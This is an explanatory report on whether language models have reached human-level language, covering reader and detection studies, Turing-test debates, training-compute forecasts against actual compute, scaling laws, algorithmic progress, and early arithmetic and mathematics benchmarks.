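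Fine-tuning is well suited to imitating a famous style. A model trained on everything Han Kang published has an obvious advantage in sounding like her, which may be why its lead among MFA-trained readers was much larger for style than for quality. The excerpts were also short. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought the models they tested could not control a plot and its themes over many thousands of words without human help, though they expected later models to manage it. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 among MFA-trained readers. Their 57 percent preference is therefore a result for the group and a poor guide to what any one of them would choose.

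The models in the study date from 2024, so the 27 percent figure is a poor guide to how a professional would judge a model released two years later.

### Can readers still recognise it?

Most people cannot reliably recognise machine text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) collects several earlier findings. In six experiments, 4,600 people who read personal profiles were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. Training people to spot GPT-3's writing raised accuracy only to about 55 percent. With poetry, readers were right 46.6 percent of the time and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

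People who often use language models for writing are much better at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paired magazine and newspaper articles with machine-written ones under the same headlines, then showed them to readers in random order without revealing the pairs. Four readers who seldom or never used models for writing labelled 57 percent of the machine articles as machine-written, but also about half of the human ones. Five people who often used models to write or edit, and had no training for the task, caught 93 percent of the machine articles and mislabelled few of the human ones.

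These five then read articles by other models, and articles that a model had rewritten to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of all 300 articles. Voting helped considerably. If five readers are each right nine times in ten and make independent mistakes, their majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. One of the five caught only 17 percent of the ordinary articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, the newest model in the study, and none of its disguised ones. This reader had relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human writer, which also misled the Finnish judges.

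The experienced readers looked for overused words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", predictable structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They noticed that human journalists repeat "says", while models vary it with "notes" and "explains". Inexperienced readers treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of machine writing. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when in fact machines write more grammatically.

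Russell and colleagues used models that are now about two years old. The best evidence on current models comes from automatic detection. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave recent models more than 36,000 documents, averaging about 750 words, and asked who had written each one. The models had no examples and no web access. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 percent of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. Pangram, a specialised commercial detector, also caught 97 percent and wrongly flagged none.

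Models from different companies also have recognisable styles. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 percent of stories and articles by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its accuracy for other companies was 35 percent or lower, and models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. Detection was also harder when a person had supplied the ideas or a draft and a model had written or polished the prose. Models classified about 80 percent of these texts correctly, although in some of them a model had changed only a few words.

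If readers like machine prose at least as much as human prose, why can detectors recognise it so easily?

A text is recognisable when its features, which don't have to be faults, are much more common in one writer's work than in everyone else's. Suppose that 2 percent of human articles end with a hopeful sentence about the future, and 30 percent of a model's articles do. One such ending multiplies the odds that the model wrote the article by 15, and a second, independent feature with the same ratio brings the total to 225. A reader may like the ending in a single article, but someone who has read hundreds of them will recognise it at once and may be tired of it.

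Chakrabarty and colleagues found that MFA-trained readers were less likely to choose an excerpt the more clearly a detector, Pangram, identified it as machine-written. Detectability mattered much less to other readers. When models were fine-tuned on a single author, Pangram flagged only 3 percent of their excerpts instead of 97 percent, and the MFA-trained readers' preference reversed. Clichés and other measurable habits of style explained only about 16 percent of the link between detectability and dislike, so these readers were probably also objecting to things the researchers hadn't measured.

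Human writers also have recognisable styles. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews that had never been public, all of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. It named the reviewer in 55 percent of cases. A distinctive style therefore can't be evidence that a writer falls short of human level. This is a problem for Barnett and Besiroglu's test, because a model that writes better than most people could fail it within a page just by having a recognisable style.

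It therefore matters a lot whether machines may help the judges. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules require human judges whose intelligence has not been enhanced by computers, even externally, so a judge presumably could not ask a model for its opinion. Literary editors have no such rule. In May 2026, readers accused an author of using AI in a story that later won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude about it, and many people mocked the magazine for doing so. The author was cleared of misconduct, and Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was only a few months too early in asking a model.

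People also judge text differently when they suspect a machine wrote it. In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications of moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. They were right more often than chance but less than 75 percent of the time, and showed no overall preference for the human-written justifications. But they agreed less with justifications they believed were machine-written, whoever had actually written them. Survey respondents who are told which text came from a machine would therefore underrate it.

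### Translation and implied meaning

At the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation, where professional annotators marked the errors in each system's output, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best systems in nine of the eleven language pairs. The organisers, Kocmi and colleagues, subtitled their report *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet* and called the following year's report *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. Good systems no longer differed much on simple news sentences, just as they no longer differed much on many English benchmarks.

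A good translator also has to notice what a speaker implies. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on tests of hints, irony, false beliefs and social blunders. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising indirect requests, as when someone who wants the window closed remarks that the room is cold. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. The researchers changed the questions and found that GPT-4 could usually work out what had happened but tended not to commit to an answer, so whether a model appears to match people can depend on how the question is asked.

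Evidence for English doesn't automatically carry over to other languages. The model also passed in Finnish, which researchers often class as a language with few resources. But Finnish has over five million speakers in a rich and highly digital country, and a great deal of it is online. The Finnish result is weak evidence at best for the thousands of languages with almost no written text for a model to learn from. A model can use some of what it has learned from larger languages, such as facts and ways of reasoning, but it can't infer the slang of a language that nobody writes down.

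### How much text does it take?

The lack of text matters because models need so much of it. Llama 3 was trained on roughly 100,000 times as many words as an English-speaking child has encountered by age 12.

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much of this is necessary. Competitors may train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. The small model that nearly matched people on the grammar test BLiMP was trained on about this much text, so most English grammar can apparently be learned from as much language as a child could hear.

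Models need more text to learn other abilities. OLMo 2 needed about 2,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has encountered to consistently score above chance on questions about false beliefs, which most children can answer before they start school. Children also see, touch and talk to the people around them, so the word count covers only part of what they learn from. Even so, models are far worse than people at learning language from little text.

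The amount of text a model needs to learn from matters for a theory of how people acquire language, and for anyone who wants a model in a small language. It matters less for the forecasts, most of which were about what a finished model would be able to do.

### Paid work

The fourth yardstick is whether a model can produce work that a client would accept in place of a competent person's. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closest to testing this directly. In it, AI agents, which are models that can use software and carry out many steps on their own, attempt real projects that paid freelancers had already completed. Evaluators then judge whether the agent's files are at least as good as the freelancer's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2,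 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Human level on this index is somewhere between 50 and 100 percent, depending on how many projects end in a tie. If a second freelancer, exactly as good as the first, did all the projects again, her work would be at least as good as the first freelancer's somewhat more than half the time, because ties count as successes. A score of 41.3 percent therefore does not mean 41.3 percent of the way to human level. Fable 5.2 is below the human range but no longer far from its lower end.

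These projects also require much more than language. They include architectural drawings, animations, games and product designs, and an agent can fail because a video is the wrong length or a file won't open. Such a failure isn't evidence of how well the model writes or understands the client's instructions, so a low score on the index doesn't show that a model is below human level at language. A high score would still be good evidence that it can at least follow a long brief. An index of only contracts to translate, reports to edit and letters to answer would be a much fairer test of the fourth yardstick.

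### Who says that models have reached it?

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) sorts the people who argue about the Turing test into three camps. Some believe that language models have passed it and infer that the models show signs of thinking. Others accept that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent. A third group thinks that the models haven't passed.

The first two groups agree about the conversations but disagree about what follows from them, so another Turing test won't settle their dispute. Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning is part of this disagreement. Bergen, who ran the tests that models passed, doesn't claim that passing them proves intelligence. He thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models passed by making mistakes a person would make. Segersven and Henttonen think the test measures whether someone can pass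 as a member of a particular group, which explains why the same model can convince Finns but not climbers.

The third group is right that a few minutes of chat with students is a mild test, and no results so far show that a model could pass as human in two-hour conversations with each of three well-prepared judges. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) questions whether Turing intended a practical test at all. He described several versions of the game as part of a longer argument, and public contests with judges became common only in the 1990s. Turing's paper therefore can't settle how long a test should last or how expert the judges should be.

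Some researchers would stop comparing models with people altogether. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), Umang Bhatt and co-authors argued in *Science* in August 2026 that the aim of imitating humans still shapes discussions of general AI, although few researchers use the Turing test as a formal benchmark. The writing studies give some support to dropping the comparison, because the same differences from human prose that let a detector identify a model's writing can also lead a reader to prefer it.

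Much of the dispute is therefore about what "human-level" means. If it means short, casual conversation in a major language, one can reasonably say that models reached it in 2025, when GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed a Turing test. One can say the same if it means prose that general readers like as much as a trained writer's, at least for a page or so. If it means literary writing that professionals prefer, the prompted models of 2024 fell short but the fine-tuned ones reached it. Other disagreements are about facts that experiments could establish, including how models do against expert interrogators, in small languages and on a full range of paid language work. The evidence on these is thin or, as with the freelance projects, mixes language with many other skills.

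## How much of the progress came from scale?

Most forecasters who worked from loss or test scores assumed that developers would train ever larger versions of GPT-3, and calculated how much compute that would take. Developers have since made far stronger models with much less compute than most of these forecasters calculated, largely because they also changed how they built and trained them.

### Required and actual compute

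GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen estimated that matching people at predicting text would take 2.2 million times as much computation. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden thought near-top benchmark scores would take at least 1,000 times as much as GPT-3, and more likely 100,000 to 1,000,000 times with 2020 methods.

Companies seldom publish their training compute, so most figures for later models are outside estimates. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest training run it knows of produced Grok 4, released that July. Epoch AI also gives a figure for Claude Opus 4 but labels it speculative.

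Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the company's training compute. Most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

| Forecast or model | Training compute, in operations | Relative to GPT-3 |
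|---|---|---|
| Forecast: Finnveden's minimum for near-top scores | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 times |
| Forecast: Finnveden's likelier range | 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |
| Forecast: Gwern Branwen, human-level prediction | 7 × 10²⁹ | 2.2 million times |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 60 times |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | about 480 times |
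| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,600 times |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | less than 10²⁶ | less than 320 times |

Gwern Branwen's figure is about 1,400 times the compute Grok 4 used, and the range Finnveden considered more likely is 60 to 600 times that compute. Only Finnveden's minimum is close to what developers have used.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that McCandlish's limit covers all stages of training. But the limit applies to "most" models, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded it. Nesov guesses that an even larger model, which Anthropic has put off training until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. That would still be less than 5,000 times GPT-3's compute.

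Compute has also grown more slowly than in Gwern Branwen's faster projection, which multiplied it by more than 11 every year. Epoch AI puts the growth for leading language models since 2020 at about five times a year. At that rate, a 2.2-million-fold increase would take nine years instead of six, until mid-2029. A training run that large may be feasible, since Epoch AI estimates that chip supply could allow runs of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ operations by 2030.

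### More text for each parameter

The first correction to the forecasts came in 2022, when DeepMind researchers found that GPT-3 and its contemporaries were too large for the text they had trained on. The Chinchilla law, named after the model they built to test this finding, has two terms that a developer can reduce. Adding parameters (N) shrinks the size term, 406/N^0.34, and adding training tokens (D) shrinks the text term, 411/D^0.28.

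With a fixed budget, a developer who wants 1 percent more tokens must accept about 1 percent fewer parameters. The extra tokens lower the text term by 0.28 percent, and the lost parameters raise the size term by 0.34 percent. The best split is the one where these two effects cancel:

0.34 × 406/N^0.34 = 0.28 × 411/D^0.28

Under the loss formula fitted in the Chinchilla paper, training GPT-3 on 1% more text would have lowered its loss by about 0.00070, over three times the 0.00021 reduction from adding 1% more parameters. GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, while the usual rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work is about 20.

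The formula also implies that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 2.8 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as much text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised factors of 5.4 and 1.9, respectively.

The mistake wasted fairly little compute at GPT-3's scale, but the waste grows with scale. By the formula, a model with 32 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens would have matched GPT-3's loss with about 40 percent of the compute. A developer who followed the 2020 advice up to a million times GPT-3's compute would train a model with about 4 quadrillion parameters on only 12 trillion tokens. A model with 2 trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with only about 1,500 times GPT-3's compute, roughly what Grok 4 used. These figures extrapolate far beyond the models the formula was fitted to, so the exact saving is doubtful, but it clearly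 grows with scale.

Gwern Branwen's calculation did not allow for a better split of compute between model size and training text. Finnveden's partly did, because he chose the 2020 scaling law that called for more text. Under that law, a tenfold increase in compute meant a model 3.8 times larger trained on 2.7 times as much text. At a million times GPT-3's compute, the Chinchilla split would reduce the compute needed by a further factor of about 17.

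Developers have since gone well past 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. Training this way takes more compute than a larger model would need to reach the same loss, but a small model costs less to run, and the savings can outweigh the extra cost of training.

Nesov's guesses about the Claude Opus 4 series, in a comment on backslashN's post, suggest how far the recipe has moved. They are about 450 billion parameters in use for any one token, and 60 training tokens for each of these. That makes 27 trillion tokens and 7 × 10²⁵ operations, about 230 times GPT-3's compute. Nearly all of the increase comes from using 90 times as much text, since the number of parameters in use is only 2.6 times GPT-3's. (The model would have about eight times as many parameters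 in total. In this design, called a mixture of experts, only some of them work on each token.)

### Better algorithms

Researchers have also found many ways to reach the same loss with less compute, including better network designs and better-chosen training text. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute required halved about every eight months. That figure already includes some of the gain from the Chinchilla correction, so multiplying the two savings would count part of that gain twice.

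Grok 4 appeared 61 months after GPT-3. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, each operation was by then worth about 200 operations in 2020. Grok 4's training would then be equivalent to about 330,000 times GPT-3's compute with 2020 methods, which is within Finnveden's likelier range. With a halving time of 22 months, the slow end of the estimate's margin, the figure would be only about 11,000 times. Finnveden's estimate may therefore have been roughly right for the methods he was describing, though it was far too high as a forecast of how much compute developers would need.

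He had allowed for some of this. He wrote that he would not be surprised if new designs or training methods made compute 10 to 100 times more efficient within five years, and the eight-month rate gives about 180 times over that period. But he cut his final cost estimate only by a factor of ten, partly because he thought a shortage of text might cancel some of the gain. Gwern Branwen's 2027 date made no allowance for better algorithms, and the 2038 date was based on costs halving every 16 months. At that rate, a given result becomes 30 times cheaper over the six and a half years since GPT-3, compared with more than 800 times at the eight-month rate.

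Matthew Barnett plotted his trend lines against date, so they automatically included improvements in algorithms at their past rate.

The share of the progress that came from algorithms is hard to measure exactly, because many algorithms work better in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Switching to a mixture of experts might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Suppose a developer makes the switch and also increases compute from the lower figure to the higher one. The final model is the same whichever change comes first, but the apparent benefit of the switch depends on the order. If compute grows first, the switch appears to improve efficiency by a factor of 4. If the switch comes first, it appears to improve efficiency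 by a factor of only 1.1, and the remaining factor of 3.6 looks like a benefit of scale.

With that caution, Grok 4's figures imply that compute contributed a factor of 1,600 and algorithms a factor of 200. In orders of magnitude, about two fifths of the gain came from algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms now account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress. This is plausible for 2026, when many of the best models used no more compute than the largest models of 2025.

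### Training on instructions and ratings

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so a request for a summary might get another request in reply. In 2022, OpenAI published InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models it had trained further to do what users asked. Around 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the models learned to imitate these examples. Contractors then ranked several responses to the same request. A separate model learned to predict these rankings, and OpenAI used its predictions as a reward to train the InstructGPT models.

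On requests from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was 135 times larger. A forecaster who looked only at loss would have expected the opposite, because in Finnveden's data a model with about 1.3 billion parameters had a loss of 2.2 nats per token, compared with 1.73 for GPT-3. The extra training also took little compute. For the full-size InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning stage used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

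Scale still mattered even with training on ratings. The small model lacked GPT-3's knowledge of the world, and OpenAI's raters preferred the full-size InstructGPT to the small one. The extra training mostly made existing abilities much easier to use. But if human-level language is judged by whether people would accept the work, making those abilities easier to use was a large part of the progress needed.

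None of the compute calculations accounted for training after pretraining. Finnveden's curves came from models that saw a few examples in the prompt and had no further training, though he noted that engineers could probably automate some tasks by fine-tuning models of GPT-3's size. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* asks whether people would soon be discussing models 100 times larger, with extra supervised training, as the core of an agent that learns thousands of tasks, including coding, by reward. In October 2025, Branwen added "Roughly, yes". Paul Christiano had anticipated such training most fully, since his forecast for short-horizon tasks relied on imitation followed by a smaller amount of feedback.

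Developers also trained later models on problems whose answers a program could mark right or wrong, which produced the first "reasoning" models in September 2024. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. On that index, the best models have since improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training.

### Did the text run out?

Finnveden expected developers to find at least ten times as much text as the roughly one trillion tokens in Common Crawl, and they did. Llama 3 passed that mark in 2024 with 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion in 2025, 120 times as many as GPT-3. The leading American companies rarely publish their totals, but Nesov's guess of 27 trillion for the Claude Opus 4 series falls in the same range.

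Finnveden's starting figure was a small fraction of the text that exists. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text, or some 700 trillion tokens, and that this will grow by half by 2030. Much of that text is too poor to be useful, but developers can train on good text more than once, and images, video and audio might triple the supply. Allowing for these factors, Epoch AI expects the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens to be available by 2030.

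The limit on text would have mattered more if scale had been the only way to make progress. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute needs about 1.5 quadrillion tokens. That is roughly twice the unique text on today's indexed web and in the lower part of Epoch AI's range for 2030. Finnveden was right that text wouldn't stop developers at 10¹² tokens, but a developer who tried to reach Gwern Branwen's figure by scale alone could well have run short of text.

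### A cent per word

The other practical worry was the price of using such a large model. In 2020, one cent bought 250 tokens from GPT-3, or about 180 words. Finnveden assumed that the price would rise in proportion to the number of parameters. A model 180 times larger, with about 31 trillion parameters, would then cost one cent for every word it read or wrote. He thought this could be too expensive for many small, menial tasks, but he expected cheaper hardware and better algorithms to keep the actual price lower.

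The price per token has not risen since GPT-3. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. That was less per token than GPT-3 had cost, for a far better model. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that this is faster than for any earlier transformative technology.

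Finnveden wrongly expected that better models would have to be much larger. Nesov guesses that the Claude Opus 4 series uses only 2.6 times as many parameters per token as GPT-3 did. But a finished word can still cost a cent, because current models often write long passages of reasoning before they answer. At the Opus 4.5 price, a word costs a cent when the model writes 400 tokens for every word it delivers, which is a lot for an email but quite possible for a hard problem.

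### GPT-4.5 and the loss curves

OpenAI came close to testing the effect of scale alone with GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found the model disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

Until GPT-5, each new GPT had been roughly 100 times larger than the last. Another such step would have required about 10²⁷ operations, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. It had found better returns in the later stages of training. Epoch AI thinks competition left OpenAI too little time to scale up those stages on a model as large as GPT-4.5.

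These figures count only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for less than half of research compute at each of the three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Researchers use much of the rest to find and test better methods. Some of the progress attributed to algorithms in the calculations above therefore also depended on more compute, although not on larger models.

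Models have kept getting better at predicting text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss, or prediction error, of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures. Both sets of figures show loss falling over time. 机器之心 notes a large drop for an unreleased Anthropic model from November, which scores well above Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability.

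Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss still helps forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. Loss does not reflect the second stage, in which models are trained with rewards to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Forecasters who extended the curves in 2020 were therefore right to expect steady gains from more compute, but some underestimated how much else would improve. Gwern Branwen's total was too high mainly because GPT-3 had probably already passed people at predicting text. Finnveden's was too high because developers did not have to keep using the methods of 2020. Nobody has trained GPT-3's original design with a million times the compute, so it is still unknown whether scale alone would have been enough.

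## Were machines expected to master language or mathematics first?

Most people who forecast both abilities around 2020 expected models to reach human-level language long before they could do serious mathematics. A smaller group thought mathematics was the better place to start because a computer can check the answers.

### Why language looked easier

People have written far more news, stories and conversation than proofs. Models also learn the most common patterns first. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes the usual order as letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words go together, then grammar, and finally whether the text makes sense. Each step lowers the loss by less than the one before. A model that always uses "she" for Janelle, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers its loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern Branwen estimates that avoiding errors of logic,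 such as a character who is alive and then dead ten sentences later, lowers it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Training a model only to predict text therefore does little to teach it careful reasoning until it has learned almost everything else.

Mistakes also do more damage in mathematics. Suppose a model gets each sentence of an essay, or each step of a proof, right 99 percent of the time. An essay of 70 sentences will usually contain at most one bad sentence, which an editor can remove. A proof of 70 steps has only a 49 percent chance of containing no mistakes, and a single mistake can invalidate the whole proof. GPT-3 wrote one token after another and could not go back to correct an earlier step.

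Paul Christiano's forecast for short-horizon tasks assumed that models would learn by imitation, which works best where there are many human examples. In the same 2021 exchange, he contrasted this with progress through theorem proving. But he thought theorem proving might become an important early indicator, because researchers could use it to assess large models without spending billions on training.

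### The case for starting with mathematics

Mathematics is largely independent of facts about everyday life, and a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. No program can check an essay in this way. Developers can therefore train a model on formal mathematics without needing people to judge its proofs, much as they can train a Go program on the results of its games.

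Mathematicians write in ordinary language, which poses a difficulty for machines. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Christian Szegedy, then at Google, proposed building a system that learns to read this writing and translate it into formal language with as little human help as possible. He argued that this was a promising way for machines to learn general reasoning across mathematics and computer science.

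A proof assistant can check a formal proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even can be written formally as "if a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k." Choosing k = m + n proves this, and a proof assistant can confirm it. But a careless translator might write a = 2m and b = 2m, using the same letter twice. The proof assistant would accept a proof of that version too, although it covers only the case where the two numbers are equal.

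Szegedy's plan therefore also needed good language skills, as he wrote in his abstract. The slides for his July 2020 talk, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, show a system that connects a language model, a program that searches for proofs and a proof assistant, and draws on collections of both ordinary and formal mathematical writing. He expected language and mathematical abilities to develop together, with mathematics providing the feedback. In 2022, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* reported that models could perfectly translate 25.3 percent of a set of competition problems into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle, and called the result surprising.

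The disagreement was about how models would be trained. If they learned mathematics by imitating text, as they learned everything else, they would master it late because mathematical text was scarce. That shortage would matter much less if they could learn from checked answers.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

GPT-3 learned arithmetic entirely from text. Brown and colleagues gave it 2,000 problems of each type, worded like "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers as correct. The table combines their results with the figures that *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) gives for prompts without examples.

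| Problem | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0% | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5% | 26.8% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |
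| Three one-digit numbers, as in 6 + (4 × 8) | 9.8% | 21.3% |

The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10 percent of the other arithmetic problems. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer.

GPT-3's addition scores fell faster than the extra chances for error in longer sums can explain. Its accuracy of 80.2 percent on three-digit addition corresponds to about 93 percent per digit. At that rate, it should have got 75 percent of the four-digit sums and 69 percent of the five-digit sums right, but it got 25.5 and 9.3 percent.

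Gwern Branwen blamed GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic on the inconsistent way numbers are split into tokens. According to *BPE Blues +*, 2.0 percent of four-digit numbers are a single token, 95.7 percent are two tokens and 2.4 percent are three. The number 4761, for example, becomes 4, 76 and 1. Even numbers with two tokens do not all split at the same place. To add two numbers, the model first has to work out which digits stand for units, tens and hundreds, and their positions within the tokens vary from one number to the next.

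Commas largely remove this problem because they split numbers into pieces of at most three digits that line up. *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that commas alone markedly improved GPT-3's five-digit addition, and concludes that the published test greatly understates its ability. Matt Brockman tried thousands of problems of different sizes and found that commas raised accuracy several-fold. GPT-3 also did much better at three-digit subtraction than at three-digit addition, which fits this explanation because about half of the additions have a four-digit answer and none of the subtractions do. The extra carrying in those additions may account for part of the gap.

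Other experiments suggest that tokens were not the only obstacle. In *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on numbers broken into single digits. The model became very accurate at adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers, but multiplication remained hard. When the researchers put the same kind of decomposition into GPT-3's prompt, without further training, the results were worse than those Brown and colleagues had published.

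GPT-3 also seems to have memorized some answers. In *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021), it correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999. When the researchers removed the last digit of the second number, it gave the same answer, although the correct sum was 21111110. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) attributes part of the trouble with large numbers to the unpredictable way they are split into tokens, but reports that models did much better on numbers that appear often in text.

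Later models can add almost perfectly without reading numbers digit by digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that two Llama 3 models, whose tokens can contain several digits, scored 100 percent on simple addition, while Gemma 2, which uses one token per digit, scored 98.5 percent. Gwern Branwen was right that GPT-3's arithmetic scores were a poor guide to what such models could learn, but better-trained models overcame the problem while still using multi-digit tokens.

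### The MATH dataset

School mathematics competitions require much more than arithmetic. For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 competition problems with exact answers. Most of them require insight beyond the standard school methods. In an easy one, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose (seven).

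For comparison, six university students each had an hour to solve 20 of the problems by hand.

| Model or person | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters, examples in the prompt | 3.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, examples in the prompt | 5.2% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, trained further on mathematics | 6.9% |
| Student who dislikes mathematics | 40% |
| Student with no strong feelings about it | 65% |
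| Two students who like it | 70% and 75% |
| Student who had qualified several times for the US olympiad | 90% |
| Three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 90% |

The human scores are rough, because each of the 20 problems was worth 5 points, but the gap was still very large. The medallist's only mistakes were small arithmetic errors.

The best model was GPT-2, though it was not the largest. It had trained on five million generated exercises and 100,000 from the teaching site Khan Academy. This training helped about as much as making a model 130 times larger. Size alone helped so little that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to match the 40 percent scored by the student who disliked mathematics.

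Two of their scores are enough to roughly reproduce the estimate. GPT-2 models with 0.1 and 1.5 billion parameters scored 5.4 and 6.9 percent, so 15 times the parameters added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40 percent takes another 33 points, or 26 tenfold increases. Multiplying 1.5 billion by 10²⁶ gives 1.5 × 10³⁵ parameters, nearly a trillion trillion times the size of GPT-3.

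Two scores so close together can't support an extrapolation over 26 orders of magnitude. Because the scores depend partly on which problems the test included by chance, the line could be steep enough to reach 40 percent at about 10²⁵ parameters, which is still hopelessly many. The assumption of a straight line is a more serious weakness. Scores on many tests stay low and nearly flat for a while before they climb, so a gentle slope at 5 or 6 percent is a poor guide to the slope at 20 percent.

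Hendrycks and colleagues said that scale was solving most other text-based tasks but not mathematics, where progress would need better algorithms. They did not predict that mathematics would stay out of reach. They also tried having the model write out its solution before answering, which ought to help with long problems. This lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 6.9 to 5.3 percent, probably because one mistaken step led to others. A slightly smaller GPT-2, shown an entire correct solution except for the final answer, still got only about 40 percent right. The researchers thought written-out steps might become useful once models were no longer misled by their own mistakes, and the steps did become useful within about a year.

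### A forecasting contest

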